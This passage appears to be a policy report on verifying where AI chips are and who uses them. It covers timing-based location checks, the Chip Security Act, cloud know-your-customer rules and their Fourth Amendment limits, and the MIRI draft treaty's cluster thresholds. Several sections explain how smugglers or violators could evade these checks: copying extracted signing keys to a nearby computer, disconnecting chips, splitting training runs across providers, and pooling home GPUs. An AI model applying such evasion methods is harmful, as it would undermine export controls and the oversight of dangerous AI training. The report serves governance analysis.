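Suppose our operator's 10,000 H100s are supposed to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the landmark server is in nearby Singapore. If a reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even over a radio or laser link through air, where signals travel at about 300 kilometres a millisecond, the reply would take more than 17 milliseconds.

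A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to the server but can't make it travel faster than light, so he can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. A busy network may also make a chip that hasn't been smuggled seem too far away, so the server should repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

The chip also needs time to produce its proof. If that took 50 milliseconds, the whole exchange would take 55, and the formula would allow a distance of up to 5,500 kilometres, which includes Shenzhen. The verifier could subtract the 50 milliseconds, but a smuggler who found a way to produce the proof in 25 could then pass the test from Shenzhen. The method works best with chips that answer quickly and always take the same time.

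Using reply times to locate a chip works less well near a border. If a chip replied to a server in Hanoi within 4 milliseconds, it would be no more than 400 kilometres away, but it could still be in the Chinese city of Nanning, about 320 kilometres from Hanoi. Using several servers can narrow the area, as El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) explains in its summary of reporting by IEEE Spectrum. Each reply time places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

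### Stolen keys and silent chips

The timing test locates whatever produces the reply, which may not be the chip. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, as in attestation. If smugglers extracted the key from a chip in Shenzhen, they could copy the key to an ordinary computer in Johor. That computer would sign the reply and send it within 5 milliseconds, so the server would record the chip as in Malaysia.

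Extracting a key from one chip might require a well-equipped laboratory, and smugglers would have to repeat the work for every chip. Stealing a manufacturer's database of keys would be much worse, because it could defeat the location check for every chip in the database at once.

Fleet Intelligence may be easier to fool on older hardware. It supports Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chips but provides cryptographic proof of identity only for the two newer ones, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The H100 is a Hopper chip, so for the site in Johor, Nvidia would have to rely more heavily on software running on the operator's own servers.

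An even simpler option for smugglers is to switch the chip off or disconnect it from the internet. A chip that doesn't respond might have been smuggled to Shenzhen, or it might be broken or in a box of spare parts. If 1 per cent of 100,000 chips were unresponsive at any time, someone would have to account for 1,000 of them. A disconnected chip can still train a model, because training requires a fast connection to the chips beside it but not to the internet.

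The check therefore works only if a chip's failure to respond has consequences. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June as an addition to the defence bill, would let Commerce require a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country, after a reasonable time for repairs. The government could then send an inspector or stop sales to that customer. This would work well against a cloud company that wants more chips next year, but not against a shell company that has already disappeared. Even then, the report would give investigators an earlier warning than they get now.

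### Which chips the Act would cover

Cotton's original bill covered several classes of export-controlled chips and had no exception for chips made for home computers. It would probably have covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card under US export restrictions since 2023.

Huizenga's June text excludes products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". Gaming cards would almost certainly be exempt, so home gamers would not have to let the government check where their computers are. Cards sold for both office workstations and servers would be harder to classify. The text also excludes ordinary central processors, network switches, and every chip inside the United States.

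The exemption depends on how a company designs and markets a card, not on how the buyer uses it. *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. Of these, 1,156 were RTX 4090s. They were connected to a monitoring tool widely used in AI servers, which suggests that many were not used for gaming. Lava warned that the addresses don't prove where the hardware is. The exemption protects many private owners, but it also covers a product that smugglers already use.

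The June text would also give Commerce a year to issue its final rule, twice as long as Cotton's bill would allow. The rule would apply when somebody exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it would do little about chips that smugglers have already taken to China.

### Four different functions

China's regulator accused Nvidia of location tracking and remote shutdown in the same sentence, and American critics often combine them too. A chip can report its location without reporting what it is doing, and it can do both without anybody being able to stop it. The proposals differ in which functions they include:

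| Function | Senate bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's text, June 2026 | Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting location | Required | One of several permitted methods | Yes |
| Reporting activity | Commerce must study it | Not mentioned by name | Yes |
| Refusing to run without a licence | Possible after a study | Commerce has no duty to require it | No |
| Remote shutdown | Possible after a study | Commerce has no duty to require it | No |

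Reporting location reveals the least. A timing test that locates a chip only to within 500 kilometres doesn't reveal its street address, and an export inspector mainly needs to know the country. The records could be more sensitive than the test. The June text would let Commerce keep a register of each exported chip's location and current user, and require companies in the supply chain to provide the information. Anyone who stole the register could use it to locate other countries' AI capacity. The main security drawback is that the chip or its server must answer messages from outside, which could be a problem for an operator that keeps its machines off the internet.

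**Reporting activity** can reveal much more about the operator's business. Fleet Intelligence collects data on power draw, memory traffic, communication between chips and how busy each chip is. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected training from similar readings, so software that Nvidia requires for checking locations might also show when a neocloud's customers are training a model. Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer, according to Tom's Hardware, but it has not explained what neoclouds will have to share under the new order. Software that reported only identity and location would be enough for an export audit.

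Lava's discovery shows how such data can leak. The operators had left a different Nvidia monitoring tool, DCGM Exporter, open to the internet without a password, so anyone could read the chips' exact models and serial identifiers. Lava found more than 12,000 GPUs worldwide this way, belonging to nearly 300 organisations, and could see that almost 60 per cent were idle at the time. Lava also found a flaw, which Nvidia has since fixed, that let an outsider crash the tool. Under a compulsory scheme, an attacker could use a similar flaw to make an honest operator's chips stop reporting and look smuggled.

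**Making chips refuse to run without a licence** gives an outside authority some control over them. Foster plans to propose in 2027 that each advanced processor must verify its licence before it connects. Smugglers could no longer avoid the check by keeping a chip offline, because its licence would eventually run out. The authority would learn little about the chip's work, but the chip's users would depend on the authority to keep it running. If chips renewed their licences on the last possible day, a one-day failure of the licensing service would stop all of them if licences lasted one day, but only about 3 per cent if licences lasted 30 days and expired on different dates. Longer licences are therefore safer for honest users, but they give smugglers more time to use a chip before it stops.

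**Remote shutdown** needs no information from the chip, so it could be the most private of the four, but it is also by far the most dangerous. An attacker who stole a shutdown key could within minutes disable every chip that accepts it, whereas a stolen key for issuing licences could let smuggled chips run but couldn't by itself stop legitimate ones.

### The Clipper chip comparison

Nvidia argues in a post that built-in controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because one flaw could affect every chip and the owner could not remove it. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also notes that medical scanners, radar tracking systems and self-driving cars use its products. The argument is strong against remote shutdown, although a law limited to data-centre chips would probably not cover many of the devices Nvidia lists.

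Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government read them using stored keys, a system known as key escrow. Nvidia says that researchers found basic flaws, that the system created central weaknesses adversaries could exploit, and that the government's access damaged users' confidence.

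The comparison with Clipper doesn't fit location checks very well. Clipper's stored keys could open people's private messages, but a landmark server needs only a public key to check a chip's signature, and that key would be useless to a thief. The comparison fits licences and remote shutdown better, because whoever controls a central key or service has power over other people's machines. Nvidia's point about confidence applies to all four, since Chinese officials objected to tracking before the United States had required any.

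The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes the broader claim that even compulsory location checks would weaken the systems that rely on the chips, including those of allies. This is a fair concern because any new software that accepts outside messages can contain flaws, but the seriousness of the risk depends on the design. Using the chip's existing signing function should add less risk than building a new circuit, and the June text would bar reading it as an order to change the hardware.

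Supporters reply that the Act has nothing to do with kill switches, and the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" them. That overstates the June text. Under that text, nothing in the section may "be construed to direct" Commerce to require a kill switch, or anything else that would hinder a chip's functions or meaningfully undermine its security. Commerce would have no duty to require a kill switch, but the text does not plainly prohibit one, and Commerce would keep broad discretion over later mechanisms.

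Other replies concern whether the checks are practical. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that signal-based checks were the cheapest of the permitted options, according to MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Infobae. The magazine also considers them the hardest to evade. This and Foster's account of his talks with Nvidia are decent evidence against the industry's claim that the requirements may be unworkable. They don't rebut the argument about hackers, because a cheap check can still be insecure.

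Since August 2025, both sides have weakened their own assurances. Nvidia distinguished dangerous hardware controls from "optional software features, controlled by the user", but its order requires foreign neoclouds to install its software agent, whose code is published. Foster supports a bill whose defenders promise that it won't let anyone turn chips off, but plans to follow it with one that would stop unlicensed chips from running.

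## Cloud companies that monitor their customers

A location check can show that 10,000 H100s are still in Johor, but a company in Shenzhen doesn't need to smuggle chips if it can rent them there. Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which own the hardware, bill their customers and can cut them off. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use these companies as intermediaries, much as they already rely on banks to help stop money laundering and airlines to check passengers' identities.

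### What a provider already knows

Heim and colleagues studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers. They found that providers already hold much of the information a regulator would want:

| Information | Why the provider has it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Billing and fraud prevention | Who the customer is, or claims to be |
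| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Billing | The largest job the customer could have run |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Maintenance | Whether many chips are probably working on one job |
| Activity and memory traffic of each chip | Improving the service; only some providers collect it | The type of job, and roughly how many operations it took |
| Code, data and settings | Providers normally don't look at these | What the model is and what it learned from |

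Billing records can rule out some large training runs. If a customer rents all 10,000 chips for sixty days, the invoice will show 14.4 million chip-hours. Even at full speed, the chips could not have performed more than about 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. The provider therefore knows, without inspecting the machines, that the customer did not use those chips to train a model with 10^26 FLOP.

This figure is only an upper limit. The customer might have trained one large model or ten small ones, or spent the whole time answering users' questions. To tell these apart, the provider could ask the customer what the chips are for and check the answer against the power and network records. It could do this with classifiers like those in the studies of power meters and chip counters. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that were 95 per cent accurate at distinguishing ten kinds of AI model, but warn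 that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

A customer can also split a training run among providers. If it divides a 10^26 FLOP run equally among four providers, using one after another, each will see only a quarter of the total. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to monitor how fast a customer is using compute as well as how much it has used. Combining the records of several providers would catch more of these customers, but it would also create a list of who rents AI chips and how many, which would be useful to spies and competitors.

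Some of the biggest developers own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's own use of compute, but the company would then be reporting on itself and would have an obvious reason to overlook a violation.

### From Executive Order 14110 to the remote-access rule

In January 2021, President Donald Trump told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on cloud companies' customers, to deter foreign hackers. President Joe Biden added duties aimed at AI in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. That is about 101,000 H100s at full speed, so our example site would have been far below that threshold. Biden also told the Commerce Department to make American cloud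 companies report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10^26 operations. American developers had to report their own large training runs, but the order included no way to check those reports.

Commerce proposed detailed rules in January 2024. They would have required cloud companies to identify the "beneficial owner" of every account (the person who ultimately owns or controls it) and make sure their foreign resellers also checked customers' identities (Akin, *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule On*, 2024). A report on a foreign customer's training run would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment, telephone numbers and internet addresses (Lu, *Compute Monitoring*, 2025).

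The proposal covered models with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", but left the Commerce Secretary to decide which models those were. A cloud company can't tell from the size of a training run whether a model could help a hacker. Lu points out that complying might therefore involve looking at the customer's data as well as the amount of compute.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule. The identity checks were also based on an order Trump issued in 2021, so the revocation removed only part of their legal basis. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), Commerce warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to a cloud company that trained models for Chinese firms was a "red flag" for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.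 But Chinese companies could apparently still rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy.

Commerce tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Announcing the rule, BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau, said that remote computing in third countries should not be a way around existing restrictions. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if they know the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Suppliers also count as knowing this if they are aware that it is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

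The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". The government calculates a chip's score by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At half speed, they would take about a month to perform 10^24 FLOP and more than eight years to reach the 10^26 in Biden's order. The new rule therefore affects much smaller customers, but only those with ties to a restricted country.

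#### Knowing the customer's customer

The supplier has to ask the data centre about its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that suppliers should keep records of the data centre's identity checks, including checks on whether restricted companies indirectly own or control its customers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the government will presume that the supplier knows of a violation if the data centre doesn't provide enough information. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for a restricted company.

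Suppose a Singapore start-up rents 1,000 of the chips in Johor. Before selling the operator more servers, a supplier would have to find out whether the start-up has a Chinese parent or trains models for a Chinese client. The supplier, a private hardware company, might then learn who owns the start-up and whom it works for, and some of the supplier's other buyers may be the start-up's competitors.

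Most of these questions concern who the customers are and how much capacity they get, but one licence exception depends on what they run. The supplier needs no licence if the data centre serves restricted companies only with a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, and the supplier reports the arrangement. An invoice can't show whether the chips are recommending products or training a chatbot, so the provider would have to trust its customer or look more closely at what the customer runs.

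The rule may not survive in its present form. According to WilmerHale, BIS used to advise that its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it clearer authority. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS also says that renting these chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which will probably surprise many companies in the region, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres that already provide this much power to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

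### Privacy and the Fourth Amendment

The US Constitution may limit how far the government can extend these duties. Lu argues in a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* that the government can probably demand records of how much compute a customer used, but that forcing providers to open encrypted data may be unconstitutional.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. The government conducts a search, in the legal sense, when it intrudes on something that a person expects to remain private, if courts consider that expectation reasonable. It usually needs a warrant from a judge, who must see evidence that justifies that particular search.

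Under the "third-party doctrine", people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to somebody else. In 1979, the Supreme Court held that police didn't need a warrant to record the numbers a man dialled, because he had given them to the phone company to place his calls. The Court distinguished the numbers from what he said during the calls. Lu treats chip-hours and payment details like the dialled numbers, and training data like the conversation.

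Encryption may strengthen a customer's claim because a customer who keeps the key has given the cloud company a file it can't read, much like a locked safe stored in a warehouse. Encrypting the data and keeping the key also shows that the customer expects privacy.

Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in 2001 that encryption can't create a reasonable expectation of privacy, partly because it resembles translating a text into another language, which the Fourth Amendment has not traditionally protected. His critics reply that a good key can't be guessed, unlike a language, which anyone can learn. Kerr's comparison works better when the police already have the encrypted text and decipher it themselves than when the government wants to force a provider to build a way in. The Supreme Court has never decided whether encryption by itself creates a reasonable expectation of privacy.

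#### When a company searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment restricts governments, not private companies. If Amazon decided on its own to look for dangerous training runs, its customers could claim breach of contract, but they would normally have no constitutional claim. The amendment can also apply to a company that is acting as the government's agent.

In cases about images of child sexual abuse, courts have considered whether online companies that search for the images act as government agents. Federal law requires companies to report such images when they find them, but doesn't require them to search. In 2020, a federal appeals court relied on this difference when it held that Google was not a government agent. By the same reasoning, Lu thinks the 2024 proposal would not have made cloud companies government agents, because it required them to report only what they already knew.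 A law that ordered them to search customers' training data might well make them government agents.

Appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has flagged but no employee has viewed. If a classifier flagged a training run, a regulator might likewise need a warrant before looking at the data that triggered the flag.

A provider could try to avoid the issue by having customers agree to searches in its terms of service, but courts are also divided on whether this works. One held in 2020 that a user of Microsoft's OneDrive had consented this way, while another held in 2010 that an internet company's terms did not remove the privacy of its customers' emails. According to Lu, the terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not explicitly provide for monitoring customers' content on behalf of the police.

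### Compelled decryption and free speech

Lu's other argument is about the cloud companies' own First Amendment rights. The amendment stops the government from forcing people to speak as well as from silencing them. Courts are more lenient when the government makes a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information and doing so is not too burdensome. A report that a customer used 14.4 million chip-hours should pass this test easily, but a report that a model could help hackers might not, because the provider would have to give an opinion on something it may know little about.

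If customers hold the encryption keys, a provider can't read their data without writing new software to get around its own security. Lu calls an order to write that software compelled speech, because courts have held that computer code can express ideas. Microsoft tells customers that it builds no back doors, so an order to build one would force it to act against its own stated views. The government would then have to show that it had a compelling reason and had chosen narrow means. Lu thinks a back door into every account would fail that test, because only a fraction of the data might have anything to do with dangerous models, and the people training them could add their own encryption.

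This argument is weakest where it treats code as speech. The encryption cases Lu relies on arose in academic settings, where people read code to learn from it. Nobody is supposed to read a back door, and many courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function. If a company's promises could turn its software into speech, a carmaker that advertised its engines' power might claim a free-speech right to ignore rules on emissions software. No court has settled the question. In 2016, Apple fought an order to help the FBI unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts had fully resolved the case.

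### A report that a customer passed a threshold

Under Lu's reasoning, Congress could require every cloud company to tell the government when a customer has bought enough chip-hours to perform 10^26 FLOP. The law on banks also suggests that it could. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and the Supreme Court upheld such reports in 1974. Two years later, it held that a bank's customers have no Fourth Amendment claim over the bank's records of their accounts.

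Business records still have some protection. In 2015, the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles law that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because the law gave hotels no chance to have a neutral official review the demand first. A law that let officials browse a cloud company's customer files at any time might have the same problem, which a law stating in advance exactly what to report would largely avoid.

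Nearly all the information exposed would be about the customer. A competitor who saw the reports would learn who might have trained a very large model and roughly when. The reports would reveal almost nothing about the customer's own users.

Foreign customers would have the least legal protection. In 1990, the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not cover American agents' search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. A Malaysian company renting chips in Johor would probably not be covered either. The government has been most eager to monitor foreign customers, who are the target of both the training reports proposed in 2024 and the 2026 rule, but the privacy half of Lu's argument is least useful to them.

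### Continuous data about the workload

A more demanding law might require providers to record each chip's activity, power use and network traffic throughout the day and send the records to a regulator. Lu expects usage logs to fall outside the Fourth Amendment because they are routine business records that don't contain the customer's data. It is less certain that a continuous record would also fall outside it.

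In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's location records from his phone companies. The records contained no conversations, and the companies kept them for their own purposes. The Supreme Court still held that the police needed a warrant, because such a long record of a person's movements reveals so much about his life. Lu cites the case to argue for protecting the contents of encrypted files, but it may be even more relevant to a minute-by-minute record of what someone's chips are doing.

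The government could reply that the Court called its decision narrow, and that the activity of rented chips reveals a company's work rather than anyone's private life. Companies also have weaker privacy rights than people. This reply would probably succeed against a large AI developer but would be less convincing against a researcher who rents a few chips in her own name.

Heim and colleagues would reduce the problem by monitoring only customers with enough chips to train the most advanced models. The provider could give regulators summary figures on request and keep the detailed records to itself unless an investigation or a court case required them. That seems much safer than a constant feed to the government, although the provider's records would still be a target for theft.

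At this level, monitoring could reveal the customer's training schedule and perhaps something about its model's design. The customer's users would be exposed too, because someone who knew when a person had used a chatbot might be able to match that person to a burst of activity. If a foreign health ministry ran its chatbot on an American cloud, the US government could see when the service was busy, and the ministry might reasonably object.

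### Access to code or data

Lu's argument is much more persuasive when the government demands the code or data itself. The third-party doctrine gives the government little help with files the provider can't read, and a provider that builds a back door because the law requires it can hardly claim to be acting for its own reasons.

The best reply comes from telecommunications, where federal law has required American phone companies since 1994 to design their networks so that police can carry out wiretaps. If Congress can demand that of a phone company, it is hard to see why a cloud company's promises to its customers should exempt it from a similar demand. But the law doesn't require a phone company to decrypt a customer's messages if the company has no key, so it isn't a precedent for the demand that worries Lu most.

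Congress could also try to treat large-scale computing as a "closely regulated" industry, in which inspectors can sometimes search without a warrant. In the hotel case, the Supreme Court counted only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Cloud companies could argue that they are more like hotels, since most of their customers are doing nothing dangerous.

A narrower law would be easier to defend. The government could get a warrant for one suspect's data, or require developers to open their own code before training a very large model, as the MIRI draft would. Neither would require a back door into everyone else's files. Heim and colleagues also reject direct access by providers, and hope that confidential computing will let customers prove specific facts about a job without revealing the rest.

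A general back door would expose the customer's model and methods, and its users' conversations or medical records. It would also expose customers far below any threshold, because a hospital and an AI developer may rely on the same encryption.

Foreign governments would have good reason to object. In 2020, the European Union's highest court struck down Privacy Shield, an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell to foreign public bodies. A government that objected could move its work to a local provider, but if that provider used American chips, the chip supplier might still have to ask the provider who its customers were.

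## Home computers and small chip clusters

Rules for cloud companies don't cover people who own their hardware. A researcher who doesn't want a provider to keep records of her work can buy a graphics card and train a small model at home. The MIRI draft agreement exempts small sets of chips, so it wouldn't cover her card. But the exemption is safe only while dangerous models need far more computing power than a small set can provide, and the amount they need is falling.

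### The limit of 16 chips

Under the draft, any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. Owners of smaller sets could keep them anywhere and use them without permission for any training run below 10^22 FLOP. A laboratory with 24 H100s might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this a heavy burden, since cloud customers already work that way, but the laboratory would lose the privacy of its own machine room.

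The limit is 16 partly because few private individuals would ever own $500,000 worth of chips, and nobody would exceed it by accident with a few old games consoles. MIRI's *Summary* compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so some academics would be close to the limit.

The number also suits the draft's limits on training, which start monitoring at 10^22 FLOP and a ban at 10^24. At half their peak speed in an 8-bit number format, which is twice as fast as the usual 16-bit one, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the first limit and two years to reach the second. An owner could therefore break the monitoring rule, but breaking the ban would be impractical.

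A lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably. Even so, Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to eight. In an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body could lower it immediately for 30 days, which could put a laboratory that lawfully owned 12 H100s over the limit.

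Other proposals would exempt many more owners. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only three of which set a computing speed at which licensing or monitoring begins. Two of those three set it at 10^17 and 10^18 operations a second, equal to about 101 and 1,011 H100s.

#### Memory, connections and sales

A set of chips would also need monitoring if it had more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does not include this test. Scher and colleagues added it to make it harder to spread an illegal training run over several small sites, since memory limits the size of the model each site can handle.

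Someone would need more than 40 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each to exceed the memory limit. However, in 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer with up to 512 gigabytes of memory, shared between its processor and graphics. Three of them in one flat would have 1,536 gigabytes. The draft leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to a later annex, so it isn't clear whether their chips would count.

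Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on one job. Ordinary home internet is slower than 25 gigabits a second, so neighbours' chips wouldn't form a set just by being online. But if 60 gamers, each with one card a third as fast as an H100, trained a model together, their cards would have the combined capacity of 20 H100s and would form a covered cluster.

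Governments would also have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent and to notice anyone assembling a large set. Scher and colleagues considered a compulsory register of all such chips and sales but left it out, because they expect few loose chips to remain once governments have found the big clusters. A single gaming card would fall below the threshold, but an order of four could exceed it, so a government might end up keeping records on a small film studio. The draft doesn't specify whether "reasonable efforts" means asking distributors about unusual orders or collecting the names of all such buyers.

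### How soon the limit could reach a home computer

As the computation needed for a given ability falls, by threefold a year in the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the size of cluster inspectors must watch falls just as fast. If r is the yearly fall and t the number of years, a limit that stays equally strict is

limit in H100-equivalents = 16 ÷ r^t

At a threefold fall, the limit would be about 1.8 after two years and 0.6 after three. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a home machine is worth between a tenth and a third of an H100. If h is that fraction, the limit reaches the home machine after

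t = ln(16 ÷ h) ÷ ln(r)

This gives 3.5 years for the faster home machine and 4.6 for the slower one. The result depends heavily on the rate, and researchers disagree about it:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the figure comes from | Years until the limit reaches a home machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, with data and model size held fixed | 8.2 to 10.8 |
| 3-fold | The 2024 estimate that Scher and colleagues use | 3.5 to 4.6 |
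| 6-fold | A 2025 estimate cited in *From AGI to ASI* | 2.2 to 2.8 |
| 10-fold | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.7 to 2.2 |
| 60-fold | MIRI's highest estimate | 0.9 to 1.2 |

Recent estimates of annual algorithmic progress vary widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) gives a range of threefold to 60-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives roughly twofold to sixfold, based on a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the sixfold figure but uses threefold in its own conservative forecast. The tenfold median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) comes from estimates between twofold and 400-fold, and the researchers call the method quite unreliable. The 60-fold figure, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, depends on subjectively chosen weights.

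Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* leaves out improvements in data. The 60-fold estimate includes them, because it is based on the least computation any developer needed to match an earlier model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain may come from better data. The broader measure is more relevant to home computers, because a private user can benefit from better data too.

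However, the gains may be smaller on small machines. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and the benefit of both depends on the scale of training. Three- to sixfold seems a reasonable range for planning, but it is not a measured constant.

The calculation also assumes that the rate holds for years and that home computers don't improve. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. If home machines improved that fast and the compute needed fell threefold, the limit would reach them in 2.8 to 3.7 years. But the formula counts only speed, and a gaming card with 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory can't hold as large a model as an H100 with 80.

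Once the limit falls to the level of a home computer, that computer can do what 16 H100s could do at the start, which isn't necessarily enough to train anything dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit, and models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless to them. But a higher limit wouldn't postpone the problem for long. If 101 H100s were safe today, a limit that fell threefold each year would drop from 101 to 16 in 1.7 years.

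### Training across many small sites

A single home computer may matter less than many working together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates two cases that policymakers often confuse. In distributed training, a developer spreads a job over several clusters, while in decentralised training, members of a community contribute the hardware. Both have become easier because newer methods need less communication between sites.

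In May 2025, the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. Volunteers' machines generated attempts at maths and programming problems, and a central group of chips used the attempts to improve the model. INTELLECT-2 did slightly better on those subjects than the existing model it was built from. Generating attempts is inference, which suits scattered machines because it requires them to exchange little data.

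Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, is stronger evidence because its participants did the main training over the internet. It has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is almost half the amount the MIRI draft would ban and 48 times the level at which the draft would start monitoring. Its developers say it performs competitively with models trained in the normal way with similar or larger amounts of compute.

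But each participant in Covenant-72B's training needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, together equivalent to about 18 H100s, so every site would have been above the draft's limit. The run shows that a group of small data centres can train a fairly large model together, but it is much weaker evidence about home computers, whose gaming cards have less memory and usually slower connections.

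In theory, about 385 machines with gaming cards, each a third as fast as an H100 and running at half its own peak speed, could perform 10^24 FLOP in six months if they lost no time communicating. In practice they would lose a lot of time, so more machines would be needed. Scher and Thiergart warn that if people could pool gaming cards effectively, verification would face major problems and attempts to solve them could harm privacy. They are somewhat reassured because they think whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice a large pool.

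Barnett suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower the limit on their size. They could also ask internet providers to look for traffic patterns that could come from a shared training run, or leave the search to intelligence agencies. Of these options, searches by internet providers would affect the most people, because a provider can't look for unusual traffic without also examining the traffic of households that own no AI hardware. Barnett concedes that a competent adversary might evade these searches anyway, so they could greatly reduce ordinary users' privacy without stopping the most serious violators.

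### Models that already run at home

Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. According to Barnett, a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on just a few. Memory is usually the main constraint at home. If each weight is compressed to four bits, a model with 32 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card.

OpenAI released two open models in August 2025. The smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, while gpt-oss-120b fits on a single H100. The larger model took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, five times the limit in the MIRI draft. Google's Gemma 4, released in April 2026, has a 31-billion-weight version that, when compressed, can run on one gaming card. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models a single gaming card could run were less than a year behind the most advanced ones.

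The largest open models are still too big to run on most home computers. Barnett estimates that their weights take up around one terabyte, which would fill more than 30 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. But one terabyte is less than the 1,280 gigabytes the draft would leave unmonitored, so a university laboratory could run these models while staying below the limit.

The draft would allow this. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and accept that governments can't stop people from using the ones whose weights are public. The draft's lower limit on further training, 10^23 FLOP, would still apply. But a home machine with a third of an H100's 16-bit speed, running at half its peak, would need about 19 years to reach that limit.

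The exemption for private users therefore depends on what developers release. If somebody published the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model that could run on a small cluster, monitoring large data centres would no longer be enough. Barnett thinks it might then be effectively impossible to stop people from running it. He would prefer to prevent its training, partly because nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted.

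### What it would take to monitor homes

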